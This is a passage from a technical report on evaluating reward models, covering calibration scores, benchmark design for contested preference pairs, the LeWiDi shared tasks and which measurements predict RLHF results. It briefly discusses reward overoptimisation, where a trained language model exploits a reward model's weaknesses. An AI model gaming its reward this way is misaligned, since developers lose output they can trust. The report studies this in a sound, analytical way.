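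A prediction counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. A's runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and B's from 0.3 to 1.7, so this prediction is unconfident. Combining confidence with whether the favoured response won gives four groups. For example, a model with 80% accuracy might have these rates:

| | Confident | Unconfident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (the favoured response won) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
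| False (it did not) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

*RewardUQ* reduces these to a ranking score. With accuracy $w$, confident-true rate CT and confident-false rate CF, the score is

$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\text{CT}}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-w) + \alpha w}$$

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to SCOPE's error limit. The comparison uses α = 0.2, which for the example gives

$$\frac{0.60}{0.84} - \frac{0.05}{0.36} = 0.714 - 0.139 \approx 0.58$$

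At α = 0, the score is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident. It doesn't depend on accuracy, so a model that is rarely right can tie with one that is usually right. At α = 1, the score is CT minus CF, the share of all predictions that are confident and true minus the share that are confident and false. It doesn't depend on whether unconfident predictions are right. In one of the paper's examples, two models each make 40 confident-true and 2 confident-false predictions out of 110. One gets 60 of its other 68 predictions right and the other gets 8 right. Both score 0.35, although their accuracies are 91% and 44%.

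The researchers acknowledge that any single score must treat some different models as equal, and that theirs may miss something that matters in later use. They chose 0.2 as a compromise and did not test later use.

### Calibration of the bounds

*RewardUQ* also adapts ECE to the bounds. It sorts the upper bounds into bins and counts an error only when the observed frequency in a bin exceeds the bin's average upper bound. If that average is 70%, an observed frequency of 65% adds no error, while 78% adds 8 points. For lower bounds, it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls below the average. The two errors are identical on symmetrised pairs, so the paper reports one number, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

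Setting an upper bound of 100% on every pair gives zero EBCE, so EBCE never penalises overly wide intervals. The ranking score does, because very wide intervals leave no confident predictions.

### What the comparison found

The paper compares four ways to estimate uncertainty:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, with their disagreement as the uncertainty.
- An ensemble of eight sets of small trainable additions to the language model, called LoRA adapters.
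- A model that switches off random parts of its final representation 20 times and measures how much the reward changes (Monte Carlo dropout).
- A Bayesian linear layer on a frozen model, which estimates a distribution over the layer's weights.

The researchers started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork versions with up to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of the cost, they ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They tuned the settings on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 training pairs) and also trained on data from Skywork (about 77,000 pairs) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000 pairs). They used RewardBench for the final test.

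The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method, particularly for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. Both did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. Most ECEs were below 10% and most EBCEs below 4%, although the small-network ensemble's EBCE rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

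Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. The researchers attribute this to larger models being more overconfident, noting that confident-false rates fell more slowly than confident-true rates rose. But a confident-false rate of 0.05 has little room to fall, so some of this difference would appear even without overconfidence. The calibration diagrams instead show the smaller models being slightly overconfident in their confident predictions.

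The formula may also contribute. If the example model's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and its confident-true rate from 0.6 to 0.7, while its confident-false rate stays at 0.05, its score rises only from 0.575 to 0.582, although it makes half as many mistakes. This is because each confident error lowers the score more when there are fewer errors overall.

### Widening and narrowing the intervals

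A developer can change the ranking score without changing any reward, by widening or narrowing the confidence intervals. For a model with 80% accuracy, infinitely wide intervals score 0 and zero-width intervals score 0.40. The example's score of 0.58 is higher than both, so neither extreme maximises the score.

It can still be improved by choosing which predictions to call confident. Adding a confident prediction that is right with probability $c$ helps if $c/0.84$ exceeds $(1-c)/0.36$, which happens when $c$ is above 0.70. In general, the threshold is

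$$\frac{w + \alpha(1-w)}{1 + \alpha}$$

So the ranking score works much like the penalty rule, with a threshold that depends on the model's accuracy. A developer could raise the score by narrowing the intervals on pairs above the threshold and widening them on the rest, whether or not the new intervals reflect the model's uncertainty about the rewards.

The width, set by β, also affects the comparison between methods, and other values could change which method ranks highest. The researchers set β to 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. Different methods may need different values because their uncertainties are on different scales, but β wasn't among the settings listed in the researchers' search.

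Only settings with an ECE of at most 5% and an EBCE of at most 1% were ranked. These thresholds limit how far the intervals can be narrowed, but they don't rule out zero-width intervals. If the intervals have zero width, EBCE on symmetrised pairs is exactly half of ECE when both use the same bins. A model with an ECE of 2% could therefore have an EBCE of 1% and pass both checks, even though its intervals show no uncertainty about any reward.

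Contested pairs create a stronger reason to misstate the intervals. Suppose a model has learned the exact vote shares in the half-and-half dataset. Its intervals should be very narrow, because no uncertainty about the rewards remains. Every prediction is then confident, including those on the 60:40 pairs, where 40% of single votes favor the less popular response. Its ranking score is 0.35. If it reports wide intervals on the 60:40 pairs, as though the more popular response were uncertain, its score rises to 0.51.

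## Building a benchmark that includes contested pairs

Suppose a benchmark has 60 clear pairs, where 95% of people prefer the more popular response, and 40 contested pairs, where only 55% do. One randomly chosen person votes on each pair. Model A gives the more popular response a 99% chance on every pair. Model B gives it the true share, 95% on the clear pairs and 55% on the contested ones. Model C gives it 95% on the clear pairs and 48% on the contested ones.

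| Model | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Excess over the lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 0.206 | 0.078 |
| B | 79% | 0.128 | 0 |
| C | 75% | 0.129 | 0.002 |

Accuracy ranks A level with B and ahead of C. The Brier score ranks C just behind B, with A far behind both.

The reversal comes entirely from the 40 contested pairs. On these pairs, C's forecast is only 7 points too low, but that puts it below 50%, so C picks the less popular response and matches 45% of votes instead of 55%. A's forecast is 44 points too high, but it stays above 50% and loses no accuracy. Squared error depends on the size of the miss, so each contested pair adds 0.005 to C's score and 0.194 to A's.

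A is still better than C for choosing one response to show everybody, so a benchmark should keep accuracy as a second figure.

### Which number to put first

The excess in the last column is the most informative figure, but nobody can calculate it from single votes, because it depends on the true shares. A benchmark can instead compare each model with a baseline that always answers 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever people choose. The share of the baseline's error that a model removes is its skill:

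$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{0.25}$$

B's skill is 49%, C's is 48% and A's is 18%. B's 49% sounds poor even though B is a perfect model, so the benchmark should also publish an estimate of the highest possible skill. Two independent votes per pair on a random sample of pairs are enough to estimate it. On a pair with true share $p$, two people disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the lowest expected Brier score. In this example two people disagree on 25.5% of pairs, so the lowest expected score is 0.1275.

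It would also help to report each model's skill after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on separate pairs. The best temperature would move all of A's forecasts to 79% and raise its skill from 18% to 34%. A would still trail B by 15 points because A can't tell contested pairs from clear ones, which rescaling can't fix.

### One vote on many pairs

Single votes are enough to rank models by the Brier score. If two models give forecasts $q_1$ and $q_2$ and the vote is $y$ (1 or 0), the difference between their scores is

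$$(q_1 - y)^2 - (q_2 - y)^2 = q_1^2 - q_2^2 - 2y(q_1 - q_2)$$

This is linear in $y$, so its expected value is the same whether $y$ is one person's vote or the average of ten. More votes on the same pair only reduce the noise, and new pairs reduce it further. With $N$ pairs and $K$ votes on each, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{V_{\text{pairs}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{votes}}}{NK}$$

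where $V_{\text{pairs}}$ is the variation from one pair to another and $V_{\text{votes}}$ is the variation from one voter to another. If the builder can afford a fixed number of votes, $NK$ is fixed, so the second term is too. The first term is smallest when every vote goes to a new pair.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for accuracy. To find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers, it's best to spend the budget on one label each for more examples, rather than on majority votes over several labels for fewer examples. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from experiments with human ratings of documents, where one rating on each of $n$ documents gave more stable results than two ratings on each of $n/2$.

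How many votes does a benchmark need? Take a contested pair with a true share of 55%, and compare a forecast of 55% with one of 65%. The worse forecast scores 0.08 better when the voter picks the more popular response and 0.12 worse when the voter doesn't. On average it scores 0.01 worse, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The expected gap equals two standard errors after about 400 votes. More generally, if one forecast is exactly right and the other is off by $d$, the number of votes needed is

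$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

An error of 5 points therefore takes about 1,600 votes to detect, and one of 20 points takes about 100. These are minimum figures, because when the expected gap is two standard errors, the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes twice as many votes.

With 100 single votes, model A should trail model C by about 2.4 standard errors on the Brier score. On accuracy, the same votes would give A an expected lead of only 0.6 standard errors, and reaching two would take about 1,000 pairs. Distinguishing C from B by the Brier score would take about 800 votes on contested pairs, or 2,000 pairs in this mixture.

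### Several votes to find the contested pairs

A single vote can't show whether a pair is contested. Even four votes give only a rough answer. The table shows what a builder could expect from the 100 pairs, counting a vote for the less chosen response as a dissent:

| Votes per pair | Rule for calling a pair contested | Contested pairs found, out of 40 | Clear pairs wrongly included, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
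| 4 | At least one dissent | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | At least three dissents | 34.9 | 0.7 |

With four votes, about a quarter of the pairs in the contested group would really be clear ones. With ten, almost none would be.

Other research on annotation budgets recommends even more votes per item, which seems to contradict the advice to collect one. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make model comparisons more reproducible than collecting fewer. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for at least one metric on every dataset tested, but the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

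The choice of metric probably explains much of the conflict. Pandita and colleagues report that metrics more sensitive to the full distribution of responses benefit more from extra ratings per item. A metric that compares a forecast with the observed share requires an accurate share, whereas a difference in Brier scores is correct on average even with one vote. So the advice to collect a single vote applies to ranking models by a score that is linear in the votes, but not to every measure of disagreement.

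These calculations also assume that votes are independent. If the same four people vote on every pair, 400 votes reflect only four people's tastes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tested how much this matters by simulating raters whose habits carry over from one item to the next. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. A preference benchmark should therefore recruit many voters and have each judge few pairs.

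### Reporting results by level of agreement

Separate results for clear and contested pairs show where each model's error comes from:

| Model | Brier score on clear pairs | Brier score on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.049 | 0.441 |
| B | 0.048 | 0.248 |
| C | 0.048 | 0.252 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The three models score almost the same on the clear pairs. On the contested pairs, A does much worse than the baseline, and C does slightly worse because its 48% is further from 55% than the baseline's 50% is. Even B beats the baseline by only 0.0025 on these pairs, so the benchmark should report overall skill first, with the results for clear and contested pairs below it.

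Separate results also let readers reweight the average to match their own mix of pairs. If only 10% of the pairs a developer cares about are contested, A's excess error falls from 0.078 to 0.021. If a benchmark reports only the average, a builder who adds contested pairs to get more evidence about them also gives them more weight in that average.

Using the same votes to sort pairs and score forecasts biases the scores. With four votes per pair, a 95:5 pair enters the contested group only if somebody dissents. The more popular response then averages 73% of the votes, so a correct forecast of 95% looks 22 points too high. A 55:45 pair enters the clear group only if its votes are unanimous by chance, which can make A's forecast of 99% look excellent. To avoid this bias, a builder with ten votes per pair can score each vote separately and use the other nine to decide which group the pair belongs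 to.

A builder with 8,000 votes might collect one vote on each of 3,000 pairs and ten votes on each of another 500. If 40% of pairs are contested, the single votes would be enough to detect an error of about 6 points on contested pairs at two standard errors. The builder could use the pairs with ten votes to report results by level of agreement and estimate the highest possible skill.

### Choosing the pairs

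The pairs have to suit what the benchmark is meant to measure. Questions with a checkable answer belong in a separate part, scored against the right answer. For the rest, a random sample of real requests gives the most natural average, but it may contain few of the pairs that make votes informative, which are those on which the competing models differ.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of responses on which reward models disagreed. They had ten reward models score five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two models, they chose the ten pairs of responses on which the models' score margins differed most. This gave 450 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair would have required 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better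 response in each pair, with no option to declare a tie, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a ranking.

The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did much worse than it had there. It came last of the ten models, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its comparisons, while the top model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed on 91.6%. Rankings were stable across five runs with different prompts and response models, but were much less stable when Luo and colleagues picked pairs at random.

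The 24.9% differs from ordinary accuracy because a good model can score badly if its opponents are better on the pairs where they differ. The ten agreement rates average 50%, as one would expect if the two models being compared favoured opposite responses on nearly every chosen pair, so that exactly one was right.

Disagreement among reward models also differs from disagreement among people. Luo and colleagues had three language researchers judge 200 of the selected pairs, and Claude matched their majority verdict on 94.5%. As in the recheck of RewardBench, a match rate this high would be unlikely if most of the pairs were closely contested. So the method seems to have mostly found pairs that some reward models get wrong rather than pairs that divide people.

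A builder could adapt the method by choosing the pairs on which the models' *probabilities* differ most and collecting human votes on them. A and C differ by 51 points on the contested pairs, and about 30 votes on those pairs would separate the two models at two standard errors. However, the builder would have to keep these pairs separate from the random sample, because an average over them depends on which models were used to select them.

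### Ties and strength of preference

How ties are counted can change a vote share considerably. Suppose 40% of voters prefer the first response, 20% prefer the second and 40% call it a tie. The first response's share is 67% if the builder drops the ties, 60% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side, and 40% if ties count only toward the total. Any of these figures could be reasonable to publish, but a forecast can't match all three, so the builder has to state the rule before anyone submits a model.

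It's safer to record five options (much better, slightly better, tie, slightly worse, much worse) and release the individual votes so that anyone can calculate the share under any rule. The five options also show whether annotators are indifferent or strongly divided.

Manhattan distance can misjudge forecasts over ordered options because it ignores their order. Suppose half of voters say "much better" and half say "much worse". One model predicts that everyone will call a tie, and another predicts half "slightly better" and half "slightly worse". The second forecast is closer to the votes, but both get the same Manhattan distance because neither puts any probability on the options that people chose.

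For its datasets with ordered ratings, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* used the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. The forecast of a tie has a distance of 2 and the forecast of slight preferences has a distance of 1. But it adds up absolute differences between cumulative shares, so with few votes it can, like other absolute distances, favour a median over the true share. Squaring the differences before adding them gives the ranked probability score, which is proper. The two forecasts would then score 1 and 0.5 above the lowest possible score.

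An ordinary reward model outputs only a margin, so it can't predict all five options without extra cut-offs, like those in Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model. The benchmark should therefore report the skill score for preference probabilities for every model, and add the score for all five options for models that can predict them.

### The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks

The longest practical trial of this kind of scoring comes from outside preference learning. Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, in which teams predict how annotators will divide over a text. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, describe the second edition, which used four datasets about offensive or abusive language:

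| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 1,120 tweets | 6 | 69% |
| ArMIS | 943 Arabic tweets | 3 | 65% |
| ConvAbuse | 4,050 conversations with chatbots | 2 to 8 | 86% |
| MD-Agreement | 10,753 tweets | 5 | 42% |

MD-Agreement has the least agreement because its creators deliberately chose tweets likely to divide people. A later study of its test set attributed over 65% of the disagreement to subjective judgment and less than 1% to careless annotators.

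The organisers ranked teams by cross-entropy, the log score measured against the observed vote shares. They also reported F1, which, like accuracy, compares a system's chosen label with the majority label. The two rankings were fairly similar, and the same two teams finished first or second in both, counting ties. But a team that trained without using the disagreements came joint 13th by F1 and joint 18th by cross-entropy.

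The difference was larger on ArMIS. The two systems with the best F1 there, 84.8, tied for 14th by cross-entropy, at 0.666. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.693, so the systems that were best at picking winners barely beat that baseline at predicting vote shares. The two systems with the best cross-entropy scored 0.469 and had F1 scores of 82.1 and 83.2.

The competition should have included a baseline that always answers 50%. The organisers' baseline gave every text the most common label, which scores very badly under the log score because it is certain and often wrong. All but one of the 25 systems on HS-Brexit beat it, but eight scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

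Leonardelli and colleagues also split the results of the 14 best systems by level of agreement. On items with 40–60% agreement, the systems' hard labels were wrong 46% of the time. Cross-entropy and F1 were only weakly correlated on low-agreement items, but moderately correlated on the others.

The 46% error rate is due more to the labels than to the systems. When five people split three to two, the majority label is no more reliable than a single vote, because the two pairs of opposing votes cancel out and leave one. If the true share is 55%, even a perfect system will be wrong on 45% of such items. Where the votes tied, the organisers chose the hard label at random, so every system would be wrong half the time. Good systems can therefore be expected to get about 46% of these items wrong, and F1 is unlikely to rank them reliably.

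HS-Brexit also shows why a benchmark should record who voted. Three of its annotators were Muslim immigrants to the UK and three were a control group. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, all the immigrants had marked the tweet as hate speech and none of the control group had. A 50% label on such a tweet does not show that each group was unanimous.

The 2025 edition moved to sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. It dropped F1 and cross-entropy, and added a second task, predicting each individual annotator's answer. The three teams that best predicted distributions first predicted individual answers and then combined them. Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tasks, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't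 show how well this approach would work for new voters, whom a preference benchmark would normally use.

Two features of the 2025 competition would suit a preference benchmark. Systems shared a rank when a statistical test found no significant difference between their item-by-item scores and those of the best system in their group. On the paraphrase data, three systems tied for first with distances of 0.98, 1.12 and 1.20. The competition also included a more demanding baseline, the most common answer in the training data. Only the winning team significantly beat it at predicting individual judgments of irony.

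### Reordered models in medical imaging

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that using vote shares can change a leaderboard. The study tested image classifiers on skin lesions and chest X-rays that several people had labelled, and compared ordinary AUROC with a "soft" version. In the soft version, an image that six of ten experts marked positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

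For detecting a collapsed lung in one X-ray dataset, EfficientNet had the best ordinary AUROC, 0.958 against 0.928 for VGG-16, but with soft labels VGG-16 led by 0.924 to 0.903. Among ten systems from a public leaderboard for detecting an enlarged heart, the system ranked first by ordinary AUROC fell to sixth with soft labels, and the fourth rose to first. The ten soft scores were all between 0.822 and 0.836, so the new order may not be reliable either.

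Lionetti and colleagues tested reliability by repeatedly resampling the annotations and recalculating the rankings. Soft labels made the rankings significantly more stable on three of nine tasks for AUROC and eight of nine for average precision, another measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. They recommend that benchmark creators release the individual annotations and that researchers report both kinds of score.

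Like accuracy, both measures depend only on the order of a model's predictions. A preference benchmark that used them with soft labels would therefore still need the Brier score to detect margins that are too large.

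## Whether training uses the probability or only the order

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of a reward model's scores, because the system returns whichever response scores highest. Temperature scaling doesn't change the choice, since it multiplies every margin by the same positive number. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n sampling, whatever the size of its margins.

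This fits the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. Factuality scores predicted the results best. Scores in Ties, the only domain where margins count, predicted them less well, but none of the seven tests directly measured the skill that Ties tests.

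Accuracy over all pairs doesn't quite measure how well a reward model works for best-of-n, though, because best-of-n uses only the top-ranked response. Suppose a prompt has four responses of different quality. A reward model that ranks the best response first but reverses the other three gets only three of the six pairs right, yet it still selects the best response. A model that only swaps the top two gets five pairs right but selects the second-best response. RewardBench 2 mostly avoids this problem because the correct response has to score higher than all three incorrect ones.

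Best-of-n also rarely returns the answers a minority prefers, even when the reward model is calibrated. Suppose a language model writes short and long necklace answers equally often, and the reward model scores every short answer slightly higher because 60% of people prefer them. A system that samples 16 answers will return a long one only if all 16 are long, which happens about once in 65,000 prompts. That rate would be the same if 95% of people preferred short answers.

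### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the size of the rewards matters too. A developer usually trains the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give response $y$, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. As *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes, this problem has an exact solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so the slope

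$$r(y) - b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - b$$

must be the same for every response. Setting the slopes for A and B equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{b}\right)$$

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(margin/b). If the reward model is calibrated, exp(margin) is the odds that a person prefers A. For a 60% preference, these odds are 1.5. With $b = 0.1$, the factor is then $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 98% of the time.

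The table shows how often the trained model gives A rather than B, starting from equal odds. Malik and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their reinforcement-learning experiments.

| Calibrated preference for A | b = 1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

So calibration limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, though it doesn't by itself preserve a 60:40 split. Suppose the starting model produces B a thousand times as often as A. With $b = 0.1$ and a calibrated 60% preference for A, the trained model produces A about 5% of the time. If the reward model's margins are ten times too large, the slight preference for A outweighs the starting model's odds, and the trained model produces A almost always.

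Multiplying every margin by ten has the same effect as dividing $b$ by ten. Developers often choose $b$ by trying several values, so they may correct for a reward model's uniform overconfidence without noticing it. But changing $b$, like temperature scaling, can't improve resolution, so resolution matters more for this kind of training than a high ECE that rescaling could fix.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum, but developers usually stop much earlier. Margins still matter from the start. With two possible responses, the initial push towards the higher-scoring one is proportional to the margin. A calibrated 95:5 pair has a margin of 2.94 and a 60:40 pair has a margin of 0.41, so the initial push is about seven times as large for the 95:5 pair.

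Some algorithms remove this difference. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Its original version then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the margin is 0.04 or 4. In larger groups, the division preserves the relative spacing of the rewards but still removes their overall scale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a variant without the division so that the scale of its calibrated rewards would affect training.

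### Preference matching

Preference-matching methods are a reply to the 98:2 result. They aim to make the trained model give each response as often as people's preferences warrant. One way to do this is to replace the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability across responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

The same derivation now gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \exp(r_A - r_B)$$

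These are the odds in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a calibrated 60% preference produces a 60:40 split. Calibration is essential here because margins that are ten times too large make the split 98:2 again, and there is no longer a $b$ to compensate.

This objective is difficult to use in practice because it ignores the starting model, which can write sensible text. There are far more bad responses than good ones. If a million bad responses each score 10 points below a single good one, together they still get about 98% of the probability. The reward model would need to give accurate scores even to text that nobody would ever compare. Keeping the usual penalty with $b = 1$ avoids this, but it preserves the 60:40 split only if the starting model produced the two responses equally often.

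Matching also depends on the Bradley-Terry formula holding. In the bean-recipe example, where the fitted rewards follow the Borda count, the trained model would give the verse recipe rather than the plain one 46% of the time, although 60% of people prefer the verse one.

Even a perfect match isn't always what users want. If 60% of users prefer the short necklace answer, a chatbot that gives it at random 60% of the time gives users the answer they prefer only 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% if it always gives the short answer. Matching makes most sense when variety is valuable in itself or users can ask for another answer.

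*DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a method that uses reward values to set the probabilities of a whole set of candidate responses. The paper acknowledges that the method is more sensitive to calibration than one that uses only pairwise order, and that poorly calibrated scores can amplify errors. It leaves a full test of the effect of miscalibration to later work.

### What predicts training results

In theory, then, margins should affect reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find out which reward-model measurements predict the quality of the trained chatbot. It tested a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), against votes from real users.

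PPE has twelve metrics. Seven use about 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models:

- accuracy on the pairs
- three measures of how well the reward model's ranking or win rates for 20 language models match those from human votes
- three measures of its confidence in that ranking, one of which is a Brier score

The other five metrics use prompts with checkable answers. They are accuracy on pairs, AUROC, and three summaries of how good the response is that the reward model picks from up to 32 candidates.

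This Brier score measures the accuracy of confidence about which *language model* is better overall, after combining many comparisons. It is different from the Brier score this report has recommended for pairs. None of the twelve metrics compares the preference probability for a pair with people's votes on that pair.

Frick and colleagues then chose nine reward models and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They put these nine chatbots and three models without this training on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The table shows the chatbots' ratings, on a scale like the one used in chess. The original Llama model was rated 1178.

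| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Brier score for the ranking | Rating of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.20 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.20 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.11 | 1176 |
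| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.07 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.20 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.14 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the chatbots' ratings. In the table, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and the Brier score has a correlation of −0.06. The other two confidence measures and the comparison of win rates had some predictive power, but less than accuracy. The two rank correlations had almost none. A reward model's score in its weaker categories of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average score, perhaps because training exploits whatever weaknesses the model has. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

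Nine reward models are very few. The correlation of 0.71 for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Frick and colleagues used only the order of the reward model's scores in training. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses. They labelled the highest-scoring response as chosen and one from a randomly drawn rank as rejected. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly to favour the chosen responses. Multiplying every reward by ten would have produced the same pairs and so the same chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy matters when training uses only the order, but it couldn't have shown an effect of calibration, even if calibration matters in reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may need different qualities in a reward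 model.

Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests. Before this training, the model scored 54.1, while a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as their own reward models scored 60.3. RewardBench 2 scores were a rough way to identify the worst reward models. But nearly all the models trained with reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 did about as well as the DPO version.

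The exceptions depended on where the reward model came from. Results dropped sharply when it started from a different line of models than the language model it was used to train, such as a Llama Instruct reward model used with a Tulu language model. This happened even with reward models near the top of RewardBench 2, and the drop remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

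This lineage effect makes any single leaderboard figure, including a Brier score, less useful. A reward model scores responses from the language model it is training, and its accuracy and calibration on those responses may not match its benchmark results.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy produced language models that performed differently. The paper also found that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimisation, in which the quality of the language model's output rises at first and then falls while the reward model's scores keep improving.

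Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that better predict overoptimisation. Their three recommendations all concern which responses to compare: use pairs that differ in correctness but in little else, make many comparisons per prompt across a wide range of responses, and include responses from a variety of language models. They also found that designs correlating extremely well with overoptimisation were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, so they advise against making that correlation the only goal.

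### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

Razin and colleagues explain how a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still train a language model slowly. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards for responses that the language model currently gives to a prompt. If nearly all of these get the same reward, training has almost nothing to push on. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

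$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. The bound also applies to the *true* reward, the quality that the developer wants. Variance depends on the gaps between rewards, which accuracy doesn't measure. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. It can be fast with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly, if that model gives one good response a much higher reward than the rest.

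That second model is deliberately extreme, and the proof of the comparison uses a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each response. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true rewards. They trained five other reward models on its judgments, and also made a version of ArmoRM that kept the order of every pair but moved the rewards closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that multiplying them by a constant couldn't raise the variance.

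| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained half on Pythia's responses | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed rewards | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The comparison covers only a few reward models, including the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with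 results.

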